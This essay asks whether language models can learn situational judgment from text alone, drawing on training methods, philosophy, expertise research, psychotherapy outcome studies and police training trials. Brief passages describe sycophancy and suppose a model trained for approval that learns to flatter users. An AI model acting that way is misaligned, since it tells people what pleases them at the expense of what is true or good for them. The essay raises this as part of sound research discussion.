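# Can situational judgment be learned from text without feedback from consequences?

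## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. People use them for code and homework, and also for personal advice about grief, quarrels, illness and love. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports, based on consumer surveys and usage data, that up to 20 percent of users regularly ask for it. Giving such advice well takes situational judgment, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose a fitting action when no rule settles what to do. People usually attribute this ability to experience. A manager or a nurse says the wrong thing, sees the consequences, and does better the next time. A language model goes through most of its training without feedback on what happened to anyone who took its advice, and it is an open question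 whether it can acquire situational judgment that way.

### The bereaved employee

A manager tells a chatbot that an employee's father died three weeks ago, that she has since missed two deadlines, and that her review is tomorrow. The manager asks whether to raise the missed work or wait.

The rules for this conflict, because managers should deal with performance problems promptly but should also leave grieving people alone about work that can wait. Postponing the discussion might spare her a bad hour, or it might leave her wondering for weeks whether her job is safe, since she presumably knows she missed the deadlines. Raising them now might be cruel or a relief. The right choice depends largely on facts missing from the message, such as whether her pay depends on the review, whether she has asked people to treat her normally, whether colleagues are covering for her, and whether she was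 already missing deadlines before the funeral. A longer rule with a clause for each of these would not help much, because the manager may not know the answers, and asking her would already begin the conversation.

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, call situations like this "structural indeterminacy", meaning that someone's behavior supports several readings, nobody can verify the intention at the time, and the readings call for different actions. They wrote 24 such prompts, six of them about workplace hierarchies, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. By their count, only 9 of 72 responses kept the uncertainty open, and all 18 workplace responses recommended an action that presupposed one reading. Those models are old now and one author did the coding, so the figures are rough. The criterion is also strict, because a manager with a meeting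 tomorrow has to do something, and "keep the ambiguity open" is another rule that doesn't settle which action to take.

Developers say they want models to use judgment in situations like this. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behavior that the AI company Anthropic wants from its Claude models. They generally favor judgment over strict rules, and keep firm rules for places where errors would be very serious or where people would exploit flexibility. One of their examples of a rule that can work badly is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A chatbot following it would suggest a grief counselor but would not help the manager know what to do tomorrow. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, OpenAI likewise asks for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions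 do not explicitly address. Neither document is evidence that training produces such judgment.

### What a learner can find out

Suppose the chatbot advises the manager to hold the review but save the deadlines for a separate talk in two weeks. A learner might come to know several things about advice like that.

| Kind of information | Meaning | In the case |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | The learner acts and hears nothing more | The manager closes the chat |
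| Verdict | Someone's opinion that an action was good or bad, given without observing what it led to | A personnel specialist reads the advice and calls it sound |
| Reaction | How the person addressed responds at once | The manager writes back "thanks, that helps" |
| Outcome | What later happens in the person's life as a result of the action | Four months on, the employee has recovered her footing, or has resigned |
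| Recorded outcome | A written account of what followed from somebody else's action | A woman describes online how her boss went ahead with a review after a funeral, and what it did to her |

Consequence feedback is information that reaches a learner about reactions or outcomes its own action caused, and that changes how it acts next. The woman's post could have been consequence feedback for her boss, but it cannot be for a model that reads it, however much information it contains, because the model did nothing to her.

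The case is complicated in a way that is common with advice, because the chatbot talks to the manager and the manager talks to the employee. If the manager gives the chatbot's answer a thumbs-up that evening, this is a real reaction, but it comes from the manager rather than the employee, and a day before the two of them talk. Only the manager will see the employee's reaction the next day, and it may be that nobody who remembers the advice learns what eventually happens to her.

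A verdict can also look like an outcome. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters scored advice on well-being after an instruction that began "Imagine they follow this advice consistently over the next few months." The instruction probably makes the ratings more careful, but they are still verdicts, because the raters imagined the results of the advice and did not observe them.

"Good advice" can therefore mean at least four things: experts agree with it, the chatbot conducts the conversation well (for instance, by asking whether the employee has said what she wants), the manager comes away pleased, or the employee ends up better off. A test with an answer key, the list of responses it counts as right, usually measures agreement with experts. Pleasing the manager is easier than meeting the other three standards, because a chatbot can praise the manager's thoughtfulness and endorse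 whatever the manager already seems to favor. This is usually called sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a randomized trial in which 2,302 UK residents talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers screened the advice with a classifier trained on ratings from licensed professionals and, after manual review, judged 0.09 percent of the model's messages potentially harmful. About three quarters of the people in the advice groups later reported following the advice, but after two to three weeks the advice groups' well-being was no better than the control group's. A favorable judgment of the advice therefore did not guarantee a benefit. The trial does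 not show that better advice would be useless, because it tested only one short session and harmless advice is not necessarily good. The GPT-4o in the trial was a fixed release, so it did not learn from the follow-up answers, which went to the researchers.

### How training works, and what each stage supplies

Most developers don't publish the details of how they train their models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) releases the data, code and intermediate versions for a whole family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the stages of training easy to follow.

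The first and longest stage is next-word prediction, or pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way, then on 100 billion chosen to strengthen math, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. For the larger model, this stage took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model.

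Pretraining gives a model access to what people have written, including verdicts from advice columnists, reactions in dialogue, and outcomes recorded in memoirs and forum posts. It provides no information about the model's own actions, because the model only predicts the next word in existing documents and does not act on anyone.

Fine-tuning on examples comes next. The model sees requests paired with good answers and learns to reproduce the answers, by much the same method. This is called imitation training, which means training a model to reproduce the words or choices in a set of examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential version at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the answers and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Each example implies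 that somebody thought this was a good way to answer. If the manager's request had been one of the prompts, a contractor would have written a reply and gone on to the next prompt without learning what the reply led to.

Preference training uses choices between answers. Ouyang and colleagues showed a contractor between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score that predicts those rankings. If response A scores *d* points more than response B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

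1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer each one is 50 percent. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring response has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and with a two-point lead, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

The score then becomes the reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. The main model writes a response, receives the score, and shifts toward responses that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. In Ouyang and colleagues' setup, each episode ends after one prompt, one response and one score. In the manager's case, it would end the evening before the review, so the calculation would not include what the employee did next. Some developers skip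 the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, but this changes the calculation more than the information the model learns from.

So preference training normally supplies verdicts. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors to flag potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". They asked instead about things a reader can see in the text, such as whether a response denigrates a protected class. Their contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Many later projects do not report an agreement rate; *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in most methodology sections of major papers on the technique. Even high agreement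 would not be enough, because forty people can all prefer the gentler reply to the manager and be wrong about how it will affect the employee.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) sharpen this complaint in *RLHS*. An adviser's usefulness depends on what happens after the person acts, so a rater who scores the advice straight away has to predict the outcome, and the advice influences that prediction. A reply that assures the manager that postponing will relieve the employee makes a good outcome easier to imagine, and the rater then rewards the reply for an outcome it has only suggested.

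Leading companies still use raters' choices in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the rater is increasingly another language model. This produces more verdicts but no more knowledge of what happened to anyone. Some developers also train on ratings from their own users, which are reactions and bring different problems.

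The last stage of the Olmo 3 recipe is reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check. The model attempts a math problem and a program compares its answer with the known one, or the model writes code and a program runs it. The code works or fails, so in a narrow sense the model is trained on a consequence of its own action. This is close to outcome-based training, which rewards a model according to what follows from its own actions. Nobody has a program that checks whether a review should have gone ahead. For questions like the manager's, a developer can ask a judge, in which case the reward is again a verdict, or find some way to observe or simulate what follows.

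### Two readings of the question

"Can a model learn judgment from text without feedback from consequences?" can mean two things. It might mean that text contains no information about consequences, so a model trained on it could never learn which outcomes tend to follow which actions. Or it might mean that the model never gets feedback from the consequences of its own actions, even if it has read about the consequences of other people's.

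Both appear in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, holds that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. As a claim about what text contains, this is wrong. A written account might break off after "I told her we could do the review another time, and she", where the next words would describe what the employee did. Predicting them well takes some grasp of how people respond when a manager postpones their review, or at least of how people write about it afterwards, which may not be the same. The first reading of the question is therefore false. This doesn't settle how much such accounts can teach, given who writes them and what they leave out.

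Sutton's other argument is better, and it belongs to the second reading. A model does not influence the text it predicts, and he says it does not change when something unexpected happens in a conversation with a person. Patel rightly objects that models do adjust within a conversation. If the manager returns to the same chat and reports that the employee cried and then thanked him for being straight with her, the model can take that into account for the rest of the exchange. But unless a developer keeps that report and trains on it, the next manager with a grieving employee gets advice from a model that has learned nothing from the first case. The open question is whether a learner can judge well if it has read about a great many consequences but experienced almost none from its own actions.

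People answer the question in roughly three ways. The most optimistic say that text already holds enough, because people have written down so much about what they did and what came of it that a sufficiently good reader can work out the rest. Others, more guarded, say that text gives a model expert opinion but not skill. Such a model could name the option a grief counselor would choose and still handle the conversation badly once the manager mentions a fact that changes what the right reply is. Sutton says that judgment can come only from one's own experience, because without a goal and a result to check against, nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. Patel is somewhere in between and expects imitation to provide a starting point that experience can build on. All of these views need an account of what experience does for people, who do not always learn from it either. A manager may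 meet a bereaved employee only once in several years and never hear what she thought of the review.

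## When experience teaches people judgment, and when it does not

Aristotle noted in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, around 350 BC, that young people can become good geometers but that nobody expects them to have practical wisdom. He used the term for the ability to deliberate well about what is good for people and to act accordingly. Practical wisdom is close to situational judgment, but Aristotle thought it also requires good aims.

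He thinks this is because geometry deals with abstractions, while action deals with particular cases, which people get to know through experience, and experience takes time. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Similarly, the manager with the bereaved employee probably knows that grieving people need patience, but not whether this employee would take a postponed review as patience or as a bad sign.

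Aristotle's argument shows that judgment requires knowledge of cases as well as general principles, but not that the learner must have acted in those cases. One cook can tell another, for example, that chicken is wholesome. Aristotle observed that young men lack practical wisdom, but they have seen few cases, made few decisions and lived with few results, and his observation doesn't establish which of these is the reason. A language model has read about more cases than anyone could live through but has acted in almost none of them, a combination Aristotle had no reason to consider.

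Aristotle writes that young men who take up physics or philosophy have no conviction about the first principles and "merely use the proper language". A model trained only on text might likewise produce a grief counselor's sentences without the counselor's judgment.

### Whether the learner has to care

A modern argument for experience comes from the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an applied mathematician. Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, summarizes their account of how adults learn a skill. In the case of driving, it goes like this:

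- A novice follows rules about features that anyone can recognize, such as shifting to second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10.
- An advanced beginner has learned from examples to recognize things that no list of features captures, such as the sound of a racing engine.
- A competent driver notices far too many things that could matter, and has to choose a plan that makes some of them important without knowing whether the plan is right.
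- A proficient driver senses at once that the car is entering a curve too fast, but still has to work out what to do about it.
- An expert's foot simply comes off the accelerator.

Dreyfus holds that progress from competence onward depends on emotional involvement. The learner feels responsible when a plan fails because he or she chose it. Such feelings strengthen the ways of seeing a situation that worked and weaken the ones that didn't. As evidence, Dreyfus cites Patricia Benner, who studied student nurses and found that those who did not accept both the joy of a job well done and the remorse of mistakes stopped developing and eventually burned out.

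In this account, consequences give people both information and motivation. A driver who skids learns that the car was going too fast, and is also frightened and so cares about not skidding again. People usually get the information and the motivation together, so it is hard to tell which one improves their judgment.

The case that caring is necessary for skill is weak. Dreyfus quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that chess machines are good at attaining their goal but "do not give a damn" about winning. Yet these machines have beaten the best human players for decades. Dreyfus could fairly reply that his claim is about people, who learn to recognize, whereas the machines he has in mind calculate, but he would then give up the general claim that skill requires caring. He also proposes that success strengthens a response and failure weakens it, which is roughly what reinforcement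 learning does with a numerical reward.

Benner's evidence from nurses also does not show whether emotional involvement itself improves judgment. A trainee who withdraws emotionally probably also pays less attention and thinks less about the day's mistakes, and some trainees may withdraw because they are already failing. Dreyfus partly concedes this when he writes that the learner has to take responsibility and replay the performance step by step, and that just feeling good or bad about winning is not what counts. If he is right, caring may matter mainly because it gets people to replay what they did.

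Caring more clearly affects how someone uses the skill. A manager who read people very well but did not care about them could use that skill to get the grieving employee to resign. Aristotle does not credit a clever bad man with excellence in deliberation, even when he calculates correctly and gets what he set out to get. A language model's nearest equivalent to an aim is whatever its developers trained it to increase. A model trained to increase approval could become very perceptive about people and use this to flatter them.

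The informing role is much harder to do without. Nobody can know that a certain way of approaching bereaved people tends to go well unless somebody has found out from experience. But neither Aristotle nor Dreyfus shows that the person who uses this knowledge must be the one who found it out. Dreyfus comes closest when he argues that situations differ in too many subtle ways for any teacher to list them all with the right response to each. This is a good argument against learning judgment from a list of rules, but a weaker one against learning it from a very large number of described cases.

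### When intuition deserves trust

Both arguments leave open how much experience teaches, and in which kinds of work. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives a more specific answer. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts with impressively good intuitions, while Kahneman had spent much of his on experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed.

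They start from a definition by Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters and described intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. People recognize tiredness in a friend's voice on the phone the same way, usually without being able to say how they could tell.

Klein and his colleagues found that fire commanders usually considered only one option, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected, because the situation resembled a pattern they knew and the pattern suggested a response. The commanders then imagined carrying it out in the building in front of them. If it seemed to work, they did it. If it had a flaw, they adjusted it, and if they could not easily fix it, they went on to the next most plausible option. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. The commanders had built up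 their patterns over more than a decade of what Kahneman and Klein call "both real and virtual experience", and in years of thinking and talking about the work they had probably imagined many more fires than they fought. So even in this standard example of learning on the job, some of the learning came from cases the commanders never faced.

If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only under two conditions:

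1. The environment has to contain valid cues. A valid cue is an observable feature of a situation that is reliably connected with how things turn out. A building that is about to collapse very probably gives some sign of it. A stock probably gives no public sign of where its price will go next, because traders would already have acted on it.
2. The person needs an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which means long practice with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

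Cues can be valid without making the result certain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because good players reliably find better bets, even though they lose many hands. People can also use cues they can't name, as nurses did when they sensed infections in newborns before blood tests showed them.

A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt that he understood each candidate.

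The psychologist James Shanteau had already sorted professions by whether studies found real expertise among their experienced members. Kahneman and Klein report his lists from 1992:

| Experienced members did well | Experienced members did poorly | On both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

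Shanteau found that the successful professions tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback and material that doesn't change while the expert examines it. Most people in the middle column must predict what other people will do, often months or years ahead. Advising a manager about a bereaved employee looks much more like their work than like grain inspection.

The lists are crude, since they grade whole professions. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Psychotherapists get plenty of short-term feedback, but feedback on their long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A therapist may therefore be expert at noticing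 that a client has just withdrawn but unreliable at predicting how the client will be in a year, and success at noticing can make the therapist overconfident about predicting.

Feedback can also be quick and plentiful but wrong. Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, introduced the term "wicked environment" for settings where feedback is missing, late or misleading, so that experience can teach the wrong lessons. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often predicted which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, and so infected the patients he suspected. His predictions came true, and each case seemed to confirm his judgment.

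A manager can also help cause the outcome he expects. Suppose he believes that bereaved employees cannot cope with criticism, so he avoids criticizing one and starts avoiding her altogether. She notices, worries about her job and does worse work, and he concludes that she was as fragile as he thought. Treating more bereaved employees this way would only make him surer. He needs to know how she would have done if he had spoken to her, but his experience never includes that.

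Deciding who counts as an expert is also a problem. Researchers in Klein's tradition most often rely on the opinion of colleagues. Kahneman and Klein also want evidence that the consensus reflects real success, such as fires that spread less far. Without such evidence, a profession can still agree on who its best members are, but that agreement is based only on opinion.

### Therapists and their patients

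Psychotherapy is probably the closest test of what people learn from consequences about handling sensitive conversations. Therapists discuss grief, conflict and illness with far more people than a manager does, and some clinics measure how their patients fare.

Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), used 18 years of records from the counseling center of a large American university. They followed 170 therapists and 6,591 patients, with an average of 4.73 years of data per therapist. Before every session the patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about distress, relationships, and work or study. For each patient the researchers calculated

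*d* = (first score − last score) / standard deviation of the scores

so that a higher *d* means more improvement. The average was 0.94, about what clinical trials achieve. The center assigned patients mostly by who had a free slot, so experienced therapists did not systematically get the harder cases.

The therapists did not get better on average. Their patients' average benefit (*d*) fell by 0.012 for each year of experience, or about one fewer successful outcome per 148 patients. Even over a decade, the decline would total only about 0.12. It remained after controlling for patients' initial distress, length of treatment, caseload and the therapist's earlier experience. The decline matters less than the lack of improvement, since most people, including therapists, would expect experience to help. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study of over 4,000 therapists in which most felt they had developed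 over their careers.

Some therapists may have improved. Individual trend lines sloped upward for 67 of the 170, or 39 percent. But half the therapists had 19 or fewer patients in the data, and a trend line through so few patients can easily slope upward by luck, so we can't conclude that all 67 learned from experience.

Early termination, where a patient leaves after only one or two sessions, did become rarer as therapists gained years of experience. The odds fell by only about 2 percent a year, though, and the trend was not statistically clear when the researchers measured experience by number of patients instead of years. We would expect such a decline if therapists learn from the reactions they can see, since they find out within days whether a patient comes back. But the evidence for it is thin. Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated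 the study at a German university clinic with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients, and found largely no link between experience and any result, including early termination. They did see preliminary signs that experienced therapists need fewer sessions to achieve the same results, which would be a real gain, but Goldberg and colleagues had found no such effect.

These studies do not rule out that therapists learn from patients. The therapists in the American study had started graduate school an average of about five years before their first patient in the data, so they may have learned a good deal early on and then leveled off. Those who entered with less experience did not improve more than the others, which is some evidence against this. The final questionnaire also measures only how patients say they feel near the end of treatment, and their lives may go differently afterwards.

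### Giving therapists the results

The flat line has no simple explanation in missing information, because the American therapists could look at their patients' scores at any time. But a score is hard to learn from. Suppose that one way of opening a first session really gives patients 0.2 more benefit than another, which would be a large gain from a single habit. Benefits in the study varied between patients with a standard deviation of 1.10. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real difference), a therapist would need about

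2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.10 / 0.2)² ≈ 474

patients with each opening to tell them apart. The busiest therapist in the data saw 360 patients in all. Therapists do learn from richer signals than a final score, such as a client's face, but those signals are reactions. A researcher who pooled the records of many therapists could detect effects that no individual therapist would ever notice.

Many clinicians also do not use the scores, or expect too much of their own work. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Hannan and colleagues in which clinicians had to name the patients who were likely to get worse. They named 3 out of 550 patients, and 40 got worse. In another trial, a third of the clinicians never opened a feedback report.

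Researchers have run more than sixty studies of clinics that regularly send therapists their patients' scores. The largest meta-analysis that de Jong and colleagues cite combined 58 of them, with 21,699 patients, and found that feedback improved symptoms by *d* = 0.15. For patients who were doing badly, some analyses found effects of 0.35 to 0.49 when therapists were warned and also given tools for working out what was wrong. Many of the trials were small, and most measured success with the same questionnaire that produced the therapist's feedback. McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy*, also believe that feedback helps a little on average, but they note that a review by Cochrane, which is known for strict reviews of medical evidence, found too little evidence to support it. They add that patients sometimes adjust their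 answers to make an impression or to steer the treatment.

These trials mostly test whether knowing a patient's score helps that patient, not whether the therapist then does better with the next one. The difference is the same as between a chatbot that adjusts when the manager reports back and a chatbot whose developer trains it on the report. In a 2026 study by Zumbul and Kivlighan, 45 trainee therapists received weekly supervision with recordings of their sessions. As the trainees' hours of experience grew, their clients' distress fell (*d* = 0.31), but clients who came later in a trainee's caseload did not improve more than earlier ones. Daryl Chow, a psychologist who trains therapists, concludes that the trainees learned about particular clients and did not apply what they learned to new ones. The clients stayed for about 60 sessions on average, so they may instead have been improving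 anyway while the hours added up.

The best evidence that therapists can improve in general comes from one agency, described in the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* (a short article by Goldberg, Rousmaniere and Wampold with the same title as the 2016 study). Staff there reviewed clients' results in supervision and met an outside consultant every two weeks to discuss the cases that were not progressing and the specific skills to practice. In a study of the agency by Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues, therapists' results improved over time by a small but statistically significant amount, and hiring better therapists did not seem to explain the improvement. The study covered only one agency and had no comparison group, so it can't show which part of the program helped.

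The evidence that deliberate practice or supervision alone makes therapists more effective is weak. *The role of deliberate practice* (Chow and Miller, 2015) found that time spent on improving therapeutic skills predicted clients' results while years of experience did not, but this analysis included only 17 therapists. FORRT's replication record, *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists*, lists one attempt to repeat the finding, which failed. Miller, Hubble and Chow (2018) cite data on 175 therapists and 23 supervisors in which supervision did not contribute significantly to clients' results.

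### Skill in the session and benefit to the patient

*Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* reanalyzes data from a trial by Weck and colleagues, in which trainee therapists treated patients with depression in 20 weekly sessions. Independent raters scored the trainees' competence on a standard scale, and one group of trainees received the scores and brief suggestions as feedback. That group became more competent by the raters' standard, but their patients' depression and the relationship between patient and therapist did not improve more than in the other group. A larger trial might have found some benefit, but this one shows that learners can get better at what experts reward without any visible gain for the people they are helping.

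Psychotherapy researchers disagree about how to define expertise. In 2014 Tracey, Wampold, Lichtenberg and Goodyear asked whether expertise in psychotherapy is "an elusive goal", and other researchers cite their paper for the point that therapists usually lack the feedback they need to improve. Hill and colleagues prefer to define expertise by how well the therapist performs. Goodyear, Wampold and colleagues, in *Psychotherapy Expertise Should Mean Superior Outcomes and Demonstrable Improvement Over Time*, reject this definition and require steady improvement on a meaningful measure, typically the client's outcome.

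Whether therapists count as having gained expertise depends on how expertise is defined. Goldberg and colleagues mention a study by Hill's group in which 23 trainees got better at using helping skills and at forming a working relationship, while their patients' symptoms improved no more than before. The trainees gained expertise by Hill's definition but not by Goodyear's. In support of Hill's definition, differences between therapists accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in patients' improvement in the American data, and it seems harsh to grade people on something they influence so little. But someone has to decide what counts as good performance, and if that decision isn't based on outcomes at some point, it may only reflect professional taste.

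### What such practitioners write

This affects what a model can learn from text, since therapists, counselors and managers write a good part of the advice it reads. Their reports of how people react in a conversation probably deserve some trust, because they see reactions every day. Their statements about what helps in the long run deserve less, and readers may not be able to tell the difference from the writing. Kahneman and Klein observe that people are too confident in judgments based on flimsy but consistent evidence, and then present them too assertively to others. Optimism like that Hannan found would carry over into case reports and textbooks in the same way. Expert ratings of AI advice have a similar problem, because the raters in *When AI Gives Advice* had to imagine a person following the advice for months, and clinicians often get such long-range forecasts wrong.

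The same evidence can also support the view that text is enough. Therapists early in their careers, who have had lectures, books and supervision but only a few years of patients, do about as well as veterans. Ordinary experience after that adds nothing that researchers can measure, so a model without it may not be missing much. The weak point of this argument is that even beginners have worked with real patients, and no study here tests people who trained without them.

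Clients also write about their therapists, employees write about their managers, and researchers publish studies of therapists' overconfidence. A model may therefore be trained on both practitioners' mistaken opinions and the corrections to them. Which appears in its advice will depend partly on whose writing its developers train it to imitate.

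## What people learn from accounts of other people's cases

Therapists spend much of their early training studying other people's cases, which makes that training the closest human parallel to a model learning from text. How much anyone can learn this way depends first on whether someone has put the experts' knowledge into words.

### Drawing out what nurses could not say

Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit sensed infections in newborns before blood tests showed them, but could not at first say how. Kahneman and Klein describe how Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) took these nurses through specific incidents using cognitive task analysis, a kind of semi-structured interview. The interviewer asks what the nurse saw and what else was going on, and works out from the answers what the judgment depended on. Researchers prefer this to asking "why did you think so?" because people often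 explain their own decisions wrongly.

The interviews produced cues and patterns, some new to the nursing and medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In a follow-up that was published first, Crandall and Gamblian (1991) confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and developed a program to teach new nurses the early signs. For *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed nurses about a dangerous bowel disease in newborns and also found knowledge that was missing from nursing textbooks.

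So experts may be able to put knowledge into words when asked in the right way, even if they can't state it on request. Until someone asks that way, readers can't learn it from text. A person who had read the entire nursing literature in 1985 would have missed some of these cues and got a few backwards by reasoning from adult patients. So would a language model trained on that literature.

The studies are weaker evidence that the teaching worked. Kahneman and Klein write that the program spread widely among nurses, but they report no test of whether the nurses who took it caught infections sooner. This could have been tested, because blood tests soon show who was right. That feedback also made it possible for the nurses to learn valid cues. An interviewer could draw out an experienced manager's cues about bereaved employees in the same way, but would have no comparable test to separate the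 valid cues from habit.

### Comparing one's choices with an expert's

In 2008 Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised a way to teach this kind of knowledge without an expert in the room. Klein later developed it under the name ShadowBox. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes how it works. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few options, such as actions to take, goals to prioritize or cues to watch, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note which of the experts' observations they had missed. The scenario continues the same way whatever they chose, so they get the experts' judgments and reasons but never see the consequences of their own choices.

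DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid for a version that would teach soldiers to deal with civilians in places like Iraq and Afghanistan. Klein's team first interviewed 41 police officers and military personnel. Those known for being good with strangers treated each encounter as a chance to gain the civilian's trust, while still protecting themselves and the mission. The team wrote four scenarios around this idea. In one, Marines have accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children.

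| Trainees | Saw the experts' answers | Did not see them | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fire lieutenants (Hintze) | 14 | 15 | 86.9 points against 73.6 on the last scenario |
| Marines | 29 | 31 | 59% against 44% on the last scenario |
| Army lieutenants, on tablets | 30 | None | 48% on the first scenario, 58% on the last |

The Marines who saw the experts' answers had started at 46 percent, so they gained 13 percentage points in three hours of training, or about half a decision per scenario of three or four decisions. The 15-point gap between the groups probably overstates the benefit, because more than half of the Marines without feedback agreed with the experts less at the end than at the beginning, perhaps because they were tired. The soldiers had no comparison group and all took the scenarios in the same order, so an easier last scenario could account for some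 of their gain.

All of these figures measure agreement with experts, so they depend heavily on which experts were chosen. Klein and Borders began with eight and dropped five because they did not answer in the trust-building way that the training was meant to teach. This was sensible, since the five had long combat experience but little experience of cooperating with civilians. Still, agreement with the remaining three partly measures whether trainees adopted the researchers' own view. A Marine who noticed that the panel kept choosing whatever built trust could have raised his score on the last scenario just by choosing the same way. Klein and Borders say they don't know how agreement with the panel relates to performance on the job.

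Klein and Borders believe that trainees learn mostly from the experts' reasons and that the rankings only hold their interest. This is plausible, but no group saw the rankings without the reasons. They also cite an older experiment whose measure is easier to trust, because the right answers did not depend on anyone's taste. In 1950 Bloom and Broder gave struggling college students written records of successful students thinking aloud as they worked through multiple-choice questions. By reading these, the struggling students discovered for themselves what the others did differently, such as eliminating wrong options instead of giving up, and their scores rose.

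### From the worksheet to the street

Police training offers a better test, because departments record what officers do afterwards. A course called Tact, Tactics, and Trust, or T3, grew out of the same DARPA program as the Marines' scenarios, though it is not ShadowBox. Officers watch videos of real encounters that pause at set points, quickly write down what they would prioritize, and discuss their answers with colleagues. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to evaluations of such programs, describes a randomized trial by McLean and colleagues (2020) in Fayetteville and Tucson. Asked about a hypothetical encounter, trained officers put more weight than untrained officers did on treating the person respectfully and explaining themselves. The training did not detectably change how often they used force.

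We would expect this if the officers had learned which answer was better without learning to act on it, but the trial can't establish that. About half of the officers assigned to the training were missing from the final survey. Officers in the study also reported only 119 uses of force in Fayetteville over almost three years, so a modest improvement there could easily have gone unnoticed.

A larger trial in Chicago did find a change on the job. Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023), in *A Cognitive View of Policing*, randomly assigned about half of 2,070 officers to four sessions of four hours each. The officers learned to look for more than one explanation of what a person is doing. A teenager who runs from the police, for example, may be frightened and have done nothing worse than litter. The officers discussed ambiguous videos and did about 12 simulator exercises, in which they spoke to life-sized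 figures on a screen while a trainer controlled the replies. Afterwards they had to explain how they had interpreted the scene and what else might have been happening. Over the next four months, trained officers used non-lethal force 23 percent less often than the others. They also made 23 percent fewer arrests of the kind that often come from irritation, such as arrests for disobeying an officer. The effects seem to have faded later in the year, though the data don't show clearly when.

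The simulator, which let officers act and see a reaction, may explain the difference between the trials, but there are other possible explanations. The Chicago course also taught different ideas, and its officers went back on patrol between sessions and then discussed how they had used the training. The Chicago trial also had more officers, so it was better able to detect an effect. The number of hours does not explain the difference, because the longer version of T3 was planned to take about 23 hours, against 16 in Chicago. Nobody has run the trial that would settle the matter, in which all officers get the same lessons but only half practice in the simulator.

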